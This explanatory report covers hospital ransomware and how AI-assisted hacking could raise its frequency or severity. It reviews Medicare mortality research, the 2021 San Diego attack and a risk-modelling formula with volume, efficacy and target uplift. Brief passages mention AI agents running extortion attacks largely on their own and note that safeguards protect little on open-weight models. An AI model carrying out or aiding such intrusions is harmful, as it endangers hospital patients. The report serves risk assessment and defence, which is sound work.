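# How AI-Assisted Hacking Could Change the Harm Done by Hospital Ransomware

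## How hospital ransomware harms patients, and what AI could change

Ransomware is malicious software that locks computer systems or data so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. In a hospital, the locked systems hold the records, scans and test results that staff rely on to treat people, so an attack can injure patients. The Federal Bureau of Investigation counted 460 ransomware attacks on US health care in 2025, far more than on any other critical infrastructure sector, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) analysed claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They found that deaths in hospital rose by 34–38 per cent among patients already admitted when an attack began.

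AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks. That could make successful attacks on health care more common or make each attack worse for patients. These two effects have different causes and require different evidence, so it helps to know first who carries out the attacks and how locking a hospital's computers harms patients.

### Who takes part

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes a trade in which different criminals handle different stages of an attack and sell their work to one another. The ransomware group, whose name appears in the headlines, writes the software and often runs one site for negotiating with victims and another for publishing stolen data. It rents all this to affiliates, who usually carry out the attacks in its place for a share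 of the ransom. Access brokers sell affiliates a way into a victim's network. They gather many such openings, check which ones lead into real businesses, estimate what each business is worth and resell the best for thousands of dollars.

Affiliates do most of the work and keep most of the money. Qilin, a leading group in 2025, left them 80–85 per cent of each ransom, according to *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) by Europol, the EU police agency. Europol saw more than 120 active ransomware brands that year, many short-lived.

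Many of the criminals in this market are not experts, so a tool that supplies the skills they lack could change what they achieve. Most victims are hit by chance, because criminals mostly collect access wherever they can get it and sort through it afterwards, as the NCSC and NCA found. Some groups forbid their affiliates to attack hospitals, but they often enforce the rule only after the break-in. Attacks on hospitals could therefore rise along with ransomware in general, even if no criminal takes a new interest in health care.

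### Locked systems and stolen data

Many attackers also copy data before they lock it. They can then demand payment both to unlock the systems and to keep patients' records private, which the AHA calls "double extortion". Others steal data without locking anything. Data extortion means demanding payment not to publish stolen data, whether or not the attacker has locked anything.

Sources disagree about whether criminals who attack health care are moving towards data theft or towards disrupting care. NCSC and NCA wrote in 2023 that criminals favoured theft alone against health services, because patient privacy matters so much there. Europol sees extortion in general shifting from locking data to threatening to publish it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite shift in health care,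 from data theft towards deliberate disruption of care. Europol covers every industry, so the two accounts may both be right. Either way, a bare count of "attacks on health care" mixes attacks that stop treatment with attacks that do not, so it reveals little about harm to patients unless the two are counted separately.

Theft alone can do serious harm. Straw and colleagues describe how a hacker blackmailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, with their therapy notes, which contributed to one patient's suicide. A break-in can also lead to an outage that the attacker did not directly cause. *A resilient workforce* (Moore, Khurshid and colleagues, 2023) describes how managers of Ireland's public health service responded to a 2021 ransomware attack by switching off every computer system and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. This limited the damage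 to the network but also shut down the systems that were still working.

### From outage to patient

Downtime is the period in which a hospital works without its normal computer systems. On 13 October 2021, ransomware locked the whole computer network at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed public hospital in Hadera, Israel. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by doctors and managers there, is one of the most complete accounts of downtime. It describes what failed and what staff did instead.

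Without electronic records, staff had no patient histories, and at first they also had no lists of the patients on their wards or that day's appointments. The laboratory ran only critical tests. Staff labelled blood tubes by hand, carried them to the laboratory and got the results by telephone. The blood bank could not look up the blood types of returning patients, so doctors kept transfusions to a minimum to avoid mix-ups. Doctors could not view older scans, and they photographed new ones with their smartphones to have them assessed. Staff wrote treatment orders on paper. Managers postponed elective procedures across the hospital and sent potentially complicated operations elsewhere.

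The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, image storage in the second, patient records in the fourth, and email after eight weeks. Over those eight weeks, the hospital performed 143 operations a week, down from 243 in the same period of 2019, and bed occupancy fell from 83 to 64 per cent. Births and heart catheterisations did not drop significantly. The hospital seems to have protected its most urgent work by giving up much of the rest. But Abbou and colleagues did not measure recoveries or deaths, so their study can't show whether the patients who were treated did worse.

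There are good reasons to think ransomware harms some patients. When computers are down, staff turn to paper, which is slower and lacks a computer's automatic checks. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on health care and found late blood results, specimens labelled with the wrong name, and drug allergies that ward staff were unlikely to catch if nobody had noted them at admission. Moore and colleagues heard in focus groups that many staff in Ireland had never kept records on paper, and that some clinicians had to reconstruct high-dose radiotherapy plans from memory. Telephones and pagers can fail too. On Reddit, hospital staff described patients dying while colleagues could not reach the people they needed. Straw and colleagues include such posts in their catalogue of 316 harms, 184 of which come from Reddit. Nobody has confirmed most of these stories, and the catalogue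 shows what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

An attacked hospital may also divert ambulances to other hospitals when it cannot take them. Diversion spares it work that it cannot do safely, but patients have a longer journey and the receiving emergency departments become busier. In research that Straw and colleagues cite, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further away, in time and in distance, for attacked rural hospitals in the US than for urban ones.

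These delays can add up for a stroke patient. Most strokes come from a clot in the brain, but some come from a bleed. Clot-dissolving drugs can make a bleed worse, so doctors want a brain scan before they treat. Suppose a woman has a stroke while her nearest hospital is in downtime. If the ambulance takes her elsewhere, the longer drive delays her treatment. If she is already a patient there, the doctor may have to walk to the scanner to see the image, wait for someone to phone through the blood results, and ask her family whether she takes blood thinners because her medication list is locked. Each step takes a little time, and Straw and colleagues count stroke among the conditions for which delays of minutes to hours are decisive.

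The delay is not inevitable, however. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) examined a 2021 attack on a group of hospitals in San Diego. Stroke alerts at neighbouring emergency departments rose from 59 before the attack to 103 during it, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the time to a scan did not lengthen. A diverted patient may lose only the extra travel time, as long as the receiving hospital can absorb the extra work.

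Attacks also differ greatly in how much they disrupt, so any single figure for the harm of an attack is an average over very unequal events. Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* that after an attack in October 2026, the university's health system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Hillel Yaffe needed eight weeks to recover fully. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay caution in *Hacked to Pieces?*, the working-paper version of the Medicare study, that many ransomware attacks on hospitals reportedly cause little or no disruption.

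### A formula for yearly harm

To see where AI could enter, it helps to split the harm into parts:

**expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack**

Attack frequency is the number of successful attacks on health care organisations in a year. It equals the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Severity here means the harm to patients per successful attack.

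The formula follows *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. They estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes because AI could both draw new people into the crime and let existing criminals work faster. Their own cyber models measure harm in dollars, which are a poor guide to injury because a hospital may pay a large ransom over stolen files without cancelling any operations.

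Here is the formula at work. Every number in the table is invented, and the only purpose is to show the arithmetic.

| Invented case | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Probability of success | Successful attacks per year | Deaths per successful attack | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Twice as many attempts | 50 | 40 | 2% | 40 | 2 | 80 |
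| More attempts succeed | 50 | 20 | 3% | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Larger victims | 50 | 20 | 2% | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| All three changes | 50 | 40 | 3% | 60 | 3 | 180 |

No single change more than doubles the deaths, but because the factors multiply, all the changes together raise deaths by a factor of four and a half. If hospitals halved the attackers' probability of success in the last row, deaths would also halve, to 90.

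In reality, the factors also affect one another. If AI brings in many beginners, the number of attackers rises, but their average chance of success may fall. Average severity can also be misleading, because one attack on a supplier that dozens of hospitals share might do more harm than a hundred small attacks.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. A criminal who uses an AI model to write a ransom note he could easily have written himself gains almost nothing. SaferAI's method therefore starts from a baseline, an estimate of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and then estimates how much AI changes each factor.

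Uplift can take three forms, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call volume, efficacy and target uplift:

- Volume uplift means more attacks. It raises the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, or both.
- Efficacy uplift means that a larger share of attempts succeed.
- Target uplift means that attackers can take on larger, more valuable or better defended victims.

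Volume and efficacy uplift raise the frequency of successful attacks. Target uplift is harder to classify because it can affect both severity and frequency. An affiliate who moves from a small clinic to a large hospital group does more harm with each success, but he may succeed less often, either because the group has better defences or because he carries out one large attack in place of several small ones.

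AI has fewer ways to make attacks more severe than to make them more frequent. It could help an attacker reach a bigger victim, lock more of the network, or finish before active defenders (people or automatic systems that detect and respond to an intrusion in progress) can stop the attack. But once the systems are down, much of what happens to patients depends on factors that a hacking tool doesn't affect, such as whether the wards have practised working with paper records and how far away the next hospital is.

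### Agents, cyber ranges and thresholds

Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools. An agent can plan a task, carry out a step, look at the result and decide what to do next without a person directing each move. It could do much of the work that a criminal using a chatbot for advice would still have to do himself. One person could also run many agents at once, so agents might raise both the volume and the efficacy of attacks. The AHA already lists autonomous AI attacks among its top risks for 2026, and the first extortion attacks run largely by AI have been reported.

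Researchers cannot test an AI model's hacking ability on a working hospital, so they use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to test whether a person or an AI model can break into it. The results are most directly useful for estimating the probability that an attack succeeds, and only on networks like the simulated one. If the range has no active defenders, the results probably overstate what the model would achieve against a well-guarded hospital. They also don't measure how many criminals would use the model.

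AI companies use such results to decide when a model needs tighter control. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they expect the risk to change enough to call for new measures. Those measures can include safeguards, which stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards offer much less protection on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds measure what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. A weaker model that every affiliate can run cheaply may add much more to the harm done to patients than a very capable one that only a few vetted organisations can use.

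## The US Medicare study: deaths among patients in attacked hospitals

The severity of a hospital attack is hard to measure because one attack rarely causes enough extra deaths to stand out from the normal variation in patient deaths. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave and colleagues addressed this by pooling six years of attacks on hospitals across the United States. Some important numbers changed between the working paper of October 2023 and the article published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026.

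It was not obvious in advance whether the attacks would harm patients. News reports of cancelled operations and diverted ambulances suggested that they would. But in the working paper, McGlave and colleagues also point to a large body of health economics research finding that American hospitals often give treatment that does nothing for patients' health. If so, a week with fewer scans and procedures might do little harm.

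### An earlier study of data breaches

As late as 2018, health care security experts were telling the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that no data linked a cyberattack to worse outcomes for patients. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) describes a 2019 study that challenged them. Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann asked whether hospitals treat heart attacks less well after a data breach. They used the federal list of health care breaches and death rates at more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a breach.

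After a breach, patients with a suspected heart attack waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.23 to 0.36 percentage points, or 23 to 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attacks. The researchers, quoted in HIPAA Journal, say this wiped out about a year's progress in treating the condition. They suspected that the cause was the security measures hospitals introduce after a breach, which can slow down staff who need a patient's record quickly.

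This is weak evidence about ransomware. The federal list covers every kind of breach, including lost laptops and employees who looked at records without permission, and most of these breaches didn't disable any computers. The effect also appears over months and years, during which a hospital may change in many other ways, and a badly run hospital might both lose data and treat heart attacks slowly. If the result holds, it applies to the aftermath of a breach and is little help in estimating the harm to patients who are on a ward when the computers go down.

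### How the researchers found the attacks

To study ransomware by itself, the Medicare researchers first needed a list of attacks. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built one, the Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits (THREAT) database. They started with breaches that HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats, had collected from news sites, official registers and the forums where hackers advertise stolen data. They kept those that hit American health care providers between 2016 and 2021, then read press releases, local news and letters to patients to see which involved ransomware. They then matched the attacks by hand to the federal breach register, which lists breaches affecting at least 500 people.

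The count came to 374 attacks, with the annual number rising from 43 in 2016 to 91 in 2021. More than half hit clinics, and 82 involved a hospital. The Medicare study includes only short-stay general hospitals. The working paper counts 74 attacks on 163 of these hospitals, while the appendix to the published version lists 148 attacked hospitals.

Some attacks are surely missing from THREAT. The federal register lacked 84 of THREAT's 374 attacks, partly because a provider need not report an attack if it can show that the attack probably exposed no patient data. An attack that locks every computer but steals nothing could therefore be left out of the register. McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, think that few attacks on hospitals are missing, since a missing attack would also have had to stay out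 of the news. That seems right for serious attacks, but a hospital that restored its systems overnight could more easily have kept quiet. The average attack in THREAT is therefore probably more harmful than the average attack overall.

### Which patients to compare

Medicare claims, the bills that hospitals send to the programme, record each patient's diagnoses, dates of stay and whether the patient left alive. The researchers linked THREAT to all hospital claims from fee-for-service Medicare, the traditional part of the programme in which the government pays providers for each service.

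Comparing attacked hospitals directly with the rest would mislead, because the attacked hospitals were different to begin with. They had average revenues of $361 million, against $222 million elsewhere, and were nearly twice as likely to be major trauma centres. In 2019, 3.1 per cent of their Medicare admissions ended in death, against 2.6 per cent at hospitals in other parts of the same states. Attackers may well prefer richer and busier hospitals, but they do not seem to choose the week of the attack by any feature of the hospital. The researchers checked ten measures from the week before each attack, including admissions, revenue and death rates, and none predicted when in the year the attack came.

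The study therefore concentrates on patients who were already in hospital on the day staff discovered the attack, usually the day the systems locked. Neither these patients nor their doctors could have known the attack was coming. Patients who arrive later may be healthier or sicker than usual, because hospitals divert ambulances and send complicated cases elsewhere while their systems are down. In the working paper, the share of admissions for heart attack, stroke and sepsis fell by 1.71 percentage points in the first week. A change in deaths among new arrivals could reflect either worse care or a different mix of patients.

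The comparison group consists of patients at the same hospital who had entered it in the previous five weeks and whose stay had ended before the attack. This creates a new problem, since people who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have already left. The researchers deal with it by measuring the same gap at control hospitals, where no attack took place:

**effect of the attack = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)**

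A₁ is the death rate of patients who were in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate for patients whose stay there had already ended. C₁ and C₀ are the same two rates at control hospitals on the same dates. Economists call (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀) a difference-in-differences. If an attacked hospital always has a higher death rate than its controls, the excess appears in both A₁ and A₀ and cancels out.

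In the simplest model in the published appendix, which uses no information about the patients, the death rate at control hospitals was 2.77 percentage points higher among patients still in hospital than among those whose stay had ended. At attacked hospitals the gap was 3.95 points, so the estimated effect of an attack is the difference, 1.18 points. When the researchers added age, sex, race, poverty, chronic illnesses and details of the stay such as intensive care, the gap at control hospitals disappeared, but the estimated effect rose only to 1.27 points. The patients' illnesses therefore can't account for the extra deaths at attacked hospitals, although they do account for the ordinary gap.

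The study compares the attacked hospitals with two control groups. The first is hospitals in the same state, which follow the same state rules, but in a different hospital referral region (a regional market for specialised care). This excludes the attacked hospital's neighbours, which may be struggling to treat its patients as well as their own. The published version narrows this group to 873 matched hospitals out of 1,926. The second group is hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. These should resemble the attacked hospitals more closely, but most attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so the last attacks have few later victims to serve as controls.

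### What happened to patients

Hospitals treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer Medicare patients in the first week of an attack, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the published paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. The working paper puts the drop at 17 to 25 per cent. It also reports that ambulance arrivals fell by 26 per cent and outpatient imaging revenue by 44 per cent. The number of clinicians at work did not change, so each had fewer patients, and a simple shortage of staff probably does not explain the deaths.

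Abouk and Powell's *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) also found a large, temporary fall in patient numbers at attacked hospitals. It covers disruptive attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. Emergency visits and admissions fell by about 8 per cent in the first week and 16 per cent in the second, and took up to eight weeks to recover, HealthDay (2024) reported. The drop was smaller at first than in the Medicare data, but it lasted longer.

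Deaths in hospital rose in both versions of the Medicare study. The table shows the rise in percentage points, the average death rate in the sample, and the rise as a share of that average.

| Control hospitals | Working paper (2023) | Published version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| In the same state | +0.77 on 3.72% (21% higher) | +1.27 on 3.74% (34% higher) |
| Attacked later | +1.23 on 3.38% (36% higher) | +1.40 on 3.64% (38% higher) |

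The result using same-state hospitals as controls grew by almost two thirds from the working paper to the published version. In the working paper it was only marginally significant (P = 0.07), which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. In the published version, which used matched hospitals, it is significant at the 1 per cent level. Matching is a reasonable improvement, but the size of the change shows that the result depends a good deal on which hospitals serve as controls. The result using later victims as controls changed much less.

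The range of 34 to 38 per cent understates the uncertainty, because it runs between two best estimates that each have their own margin of error. The published standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points for the first estimate and 0.5 to 2.3 for the second. As a share of the average death rate, the rise could be anywhere from about 11 to about 63 per cent.

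The percentage increase is measured against a base of 3.74 per cent, the average death rate for all admissions in the sample. Patients still in hospital on the day of an attack have a higher risk than that, with an ordinary death rate of around 6 per cent in the simple model. Measured against that rate, the attack raised deaths by between a fifth and a quarter. Either way, there were between one and one and a half extra deaths for every hundred patients. When the working paper came out, Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital was "still a really unlikely event", and that remains true during an attack.

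An analysis in the published appendix leaves out the two largest attacks, on the hospital companies Universal Health Services and Hackensack, to test whether a few giant attacks produced the whole result. The rise is then 1.15 points compared with matched hospitals and 1.26 compared with later victims, only slightly less than before. With fewer patients the estimates are less certain, and the first is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The two attacks therefore did not create the effect, but much of the statistical confidence in it comes from them.

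The effect seems to have been larger in intensive care and among people with several illnesses, according to Straw and colleagues, who cite the published version of the study. This makes sense, because intensive care staff use computers to calculate doses and follow trends in a patient's condition, and a mistake or delay is more likely to harm very sick patients.

The working paper also gives separate estimates for severe attacks and for Black patients. In the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diversion or delays to scheduled care, deaths rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points, or 36 to 55 per cent. Among Black patients they rose by 2.20 to 2.27 points, or 62 to 73 per cent. McGlave and colleagues connect this second finding with other research in which Black patients suffer more when hospitals are under strain. Both groups are smaller than the whole sample, so the margins of error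 are wide. The margin for the lower severe-attack estimate easily includes the figure for all attacks. Severe attacks are probably deadlier, but the estimates are too imprecise to show by how much.

### From percentage points to deaths per attack

According to Straw and colleagues, the published version estimates that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, about one a month. Such a figure is the rise in risk multiplied by the number of patients exposed to it. Dividing 69 by 1.27 per cent, or 76 by 1.40 per cent, gives about 5,430, which must be roughly the number of Medicare patients who were in the attacked hospitals when the attacks began.

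SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate of 42 to 67 deaths. Dividing those numbers by the working paper's 0.77 and 1.23 per cent again gives about 5,450 patients. The estimated death toll therefore grew between the versions because the estimated risk grew. The number of exposed patients hardly changed, even though the number of hospitals fell from 163 to 148.

If the published version still covers about 74 attacks, each killed roughly one Medicare patient on average. The attacks caused about one death for every two hospitals hit. Given the margins of error, the true total could be anywhere from about 20 to about 120 deaths, or about 0.3 to 1.7 per attack.

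Averaged over all 374 attacks in THREAT, these deaths come to about one for every five attacks, because most of the attacks hit clinics and other providers without inpatients. A forecast that multiplied "one death per attack" by the number of all ransomware attacks on health care would therefore overstate deaths about fivefold.

Deaths per attack also depend on how many hospitals it hits. The typical attacked hospital had about 37 exposed Medicare patients. If the risk rises equally at every hospital, an attack on one such hospital causes a death about half the time, while an attack on a group of 22, the largest in the working paper, causes ten or eleven deaths. Target uplift could change severity most by increasing the number of hospitals hit per attack. Victims were getting larger even before AI could help much. The share of attacks in THREAT that hit more than one facility rose from 42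 per cent in 2016 to 77 per cent in 2021.

### Deaths within 30 days

The most serious reason to doubt the finding is that the working paper shows no clear rise in deaths within 30 days, a measure that includes deaths outside hospital. The estimated increase is 0.17 percentage points when attacked hospitals are compared with others in the same state, and 0.29 when they are compared with hospitals attacked later, on base rates of about 6 per cent. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero. Patients were also no more likely to return to hospital within 30 days.

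The published abstract and the outcome tables in the appendix mention only deaths in hospital. A note under one of the tables still refers to deaths within 30 days, but the table has no column for them. So neither the abstract nor the appendix gives any reason to set aside the working paper's result.

One possible explanation is that the attacks brought deaths forward by a short time. Suppose a man with advanced heart failure would have died at home 20 days after entering hospital. If an attack delays his treatment and the delay kills him in hospital on day 8, he loses 12 days of life. His death raises the number of deaths in hospital but doesn't change the number within 30 days, because he would have died in that period anyway.

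The attacks might also have changed where people died. Hospitals discharge many dying patients to a hospice or to their families, which takes orders, prescriptions and telephone calls. All of this is slower when computer systems are down, and a patient whose discharge is delayed by two days may die on the ward instead. Deaths in hospital would then rise even if nobody died sooner. Straw and colleagues quote a clinician who needed six hours during an attack to move one patient to comfort care and get them morphine. It is unclear how much of the 1.27 points could come from such delays.

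But the 30-day figures are too imprecise to show that the attacks caused no lasting increase in deaths. When attacked hospitals are compared with others in the same state, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 1.2, which includes the 0.77-point rise the working paper found for deaths in hospital. When they are compared with hospitals attacked later, the interval again includes the corresponding rise in hospital. The data are therefore consistent with no extra deaths by 30 days, but also with every extra death in hospital being that of a patient who would otherwise have survived the month. Many patients die in the weeks after a hospital stay for reasons unrelated to the attacks, and those deaths could hide a small effect.

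The estimated death toll depends heavily on which reading is correct. If we take the 30-day estimates at face value, there would be about 9 to 16 extra deaths among the same roughly 5,450 patients over six years, instead of the 42 to 67 published with the working paper. The working paper also defines the 30-day measure in two ways. Its description of the methods counts deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, but the notes under its tables count deaths within 30 days of admission. Under the second definition, if a patient had already been in hospital for three weeks when the attack began, their death would count only if it happened within the next nine days.

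On balance, the rise in deaths in hospital looks real. It appears with two different control groups, persists when the researchers exclude the largest attacks, and barely changes when they account for the patients' illnesses. Its size is also comparable to what other economists found during nursing strikes in New York. How much life those patients lost is much less certain.

### Patients and years outside the data

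The estimate is based on fee-for-service claims, which leave out Medicare members in private plans and nearly everyone under 65, including newborn babies and most women in labour. The total number of deaths is therefore probably higher than 69 to 76, but scaling the estimate up by the number of patients would give too high a figure, because younger patients die in hospital far less often.

The total also excludes patients admitted after an attack began, people who died after an ambulance took them further away, and people whose cancer grew while they waited for a postponed scan. Among patients admitted in the first week of an attack, the working paper finds that deaths in hospital rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, or 13 to 15 per cent. For the reasons given above, this could partly reflect a change in which patients were admitted. The published version finds no significant rise in deaths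 among patients already in neighbouring hospitals when an attack began. According to McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, Neprash is now leading a further study of rural hospitals and "safety-net" hospitals, which mainly serve poorer patients.

The data stop at the end of 2021. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* counts 222 ransomware breaches in the federal data for 2021 and 61 for 2024. Deaths per attack could also have risen or fallen since 2021, because attackers may have reached larger victims, while hospitals have had more practice at working on paper.

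The pandemic makes the older figures harder to apply today. Most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, when many hospitals were under heavy strain. The control hospitals went through the same pandemic, so the comparison accounts for the deaths that COVID-19 caused everywhere. But losing the computers may do more damage when wards are crowded and staff are exhausted than in an ordinary year, and the comparison can't rule that out.

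## San Diego 2021: effects on hospitals that were not attacked

When a hospital diverts ambulances, other hospitals have to treat the patients, so an attack may also harm people who never enter the attacked hospital. The most detailed evidence comes from San Diego. On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a health system with four hospitals, more than 1,300 beds and about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Staff lost access to electronic records and imaging systems, switched to paper and diverted ambulances. The disruption lasted four weeks. Research on the attack does not name the system, but Michigan Public (2023) identified it as Scripps Health.

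UC San Diego Health, which the attack did not affect, runs two large hospitals in the same city, each less than a mile from a Scripps hospital. Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor there, and eight colleagues compared three 28-day periods: before the attack, during it and after Scripps had restored its systems. Their study, *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, covers 19,857 visits to the two hospitals' emergency departments.

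### Two crowded emergency departments

| UC San Diego emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals per day | 62 | 84 | 69 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median stay of patients who needed a hospital bed (hours) | 10.2 | 13.7 | 11.3 |
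| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan (minutes) | 19 | 18 | 20 |

The paper labels 1,741 and 2,354 as averages, but they only make sense as four-week totals, so the daily ambulance figures here are those numbers divided by 28.

Visits rose by 15 per cent and ambulance arrivals by 35 per cent. Ambulance arrivals made up about two thirds of the extra visits (613 of 925), which fits the idea that diversion caused much of the surge. Hospitals across the county turned ambulances away for a combined median of 47 hours a day during the attack, up from 27. UC San Diego declared an internal disaster at the start of the attack.

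Admissions from the emergency departments rose by only 7 per cent. But *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024), a second study of the same hospitals, found that the average number of people in intensive care rose from 67 to 77, so some of the extra patients must have been very ill. The study also found that the number of patients waiting in the emergency departments for an inpatient bed rose from about 15 to 25.

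Several measures of care did not worsen during the attack. Patients were no more likely to come back within 7 days or to need readmission within 30. Brain scans for suspected strokes were no slower, and patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug got it after a median of 33 minutes, compared with 35 before the attack. Only nine patients received the drug during the attack and five before it, so the comparison of treatment times is weak evidence. Both the scan and drug times are measured from arrival at the hospital, so they exclude any extra time patients spent in an ambulance.

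The 360 people who left before a clinician saw them accounted for 5.1 per cent of visits, about double the earlier share. Dameff and colleagues did not follow them up, so nobody knows how many had something serious.

The study has no comparison group of hospitals outside San Diego, and emergency visits may have been rising that spring anyway, since they were still 10 per cent above their earlier level in the four weeks after the attack. If visits rose steadily from before the attack to after it, UC San Diego would have expected about 229 a day in May, and the attack would account for a rise of 10 per cent instead of 15. A steady rise can't explain the change in strokes, which doubled and then fell almost to their earlier level.

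### Cardiac arrests

Any harm from delays would likely show up in cardiac arrests, because the brain starts to suffer damage within minutes of the heart stopping. Pham and colleagues counted 21 arrests at the two hospitals before the attack, 38 during it and 19 afterwards. Most of the increase came from people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital.

A forecast based on four years of earlier data put the expected number of these patients at the hospitals in May at 12, with an upper limit of about 19, but the hospitals received 24 over the calendar month. Arrests outside hospital rose much less across the whole county, from 225 to 258 between the first two study periods, and that rise could be due to chance. Most of the extra patients were therefore probably diverted from Scripps and would have had arrests even without the attack.

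What happened to them afterwards is more worrying.

| Arrests outside hospital | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Heart restarted | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Left hospital alive | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Left hospital with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Good brain function here means that the patient can at least manage daily life without help. The share who recovered this well fell from 40 per cent (4 of 10 patients) to 4.5 per cent (1 of 22). With so few patients, both percentages are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent for the first and from almost zero to 23 per cent for the second. Pham and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (P = 0.02), but if just one more of the 22 patients had recovered well, P would have been 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

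The data from after the attack make the result more convincing. In the periods before and after the attack combined, 9 of 22 patients recovered well, compared with 1 of 22 during it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times, and the difference would still be statistically significant if one more patient had recovered well during the attack. But a good recovery rate of about 40 per cent is high for cardiac arrests outside hospital, which most people do not survive. Patients in the months before and after the attack may have done unusually well by chance, in which case the true fall was smaller.

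It is also uncertain whether more of these patients died during the attack. Four of 22 left hospital alive, compared with 9 of 22 in the other two periods, but the difference is not statistically significant. Part of the fall in good recoveries comes from survivors with serious brain damage, of whom there were three during the attack and none in the other periods.

Pham and colleagues suggest that diversion may have lengthened the journey to hospital, but they call this speculative and lack complete data on ambulance times. The distances do not obviously support it. A patient diverted from the Scripps hospital next door would have travelled less than an extra mile, although patients from the system's other hospitals may have come much further. People whose hearts stopped inside UC San Diego also seem to have done worse during the attack: 4 of 11 recovered well before it, 1 of 16 during it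 and 4 of 7 after it. If that fall is real, crowded wards or sicker patients are a better explanation than long journeys, because these patients were already in hospital and did not need an ambulance.

Some evidence suggests that the patients were sicker during the attack. Only 21 per cent of all arrests in that period began with a heart rhythm that an electric shock can correct, compared with 33 per cent before and 47 per cent after. Patients with those rhythms have much better chances of recovery. The researchers also lacked complete records of whether anyone saw the patient collapse or started chest compressions, both of which greatly affect the outcome. The fall in good recoveries was probably not due to chance alone, but it is unclear how much of it the attack caused.

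No later study has settled the question. A 2026 review by Straw and colleagues cites the cardiac arrest result, but Dameff and his colleague Jeffrey Tully co-wrote both that review and the two San Diego papers. The San Diego papers cover the same weeks at the same two hospitals, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Emergency visits near other attacked hospitals

San Diego may be an extreme case, since the attack disrupted four hospitals in one county at once. Abouk and Powell's study of California, *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, gives a better idea of what usually happens. It covers eight attacks that disrupted 15 hospitals and uses 355 other hospitals to account for statewide changes.

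The average attacked hospital had 741 emergency visits in the week before the attack, according to HealthDay, so the 16 per cent fall in the second week meant about 120 fewer visits. Abouk and Powell then looked for these patients at nearby hospitals, defined as those within four miles or, if there were none, the two closest, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare ransomware attacks lead to uptick in ED visits at nearby hospitals*. They found 17 such hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024). Emergency visits there rose for up to four weeks and peaked in the third week at 7 per cent above normal, about half the rise at UC San Diego.

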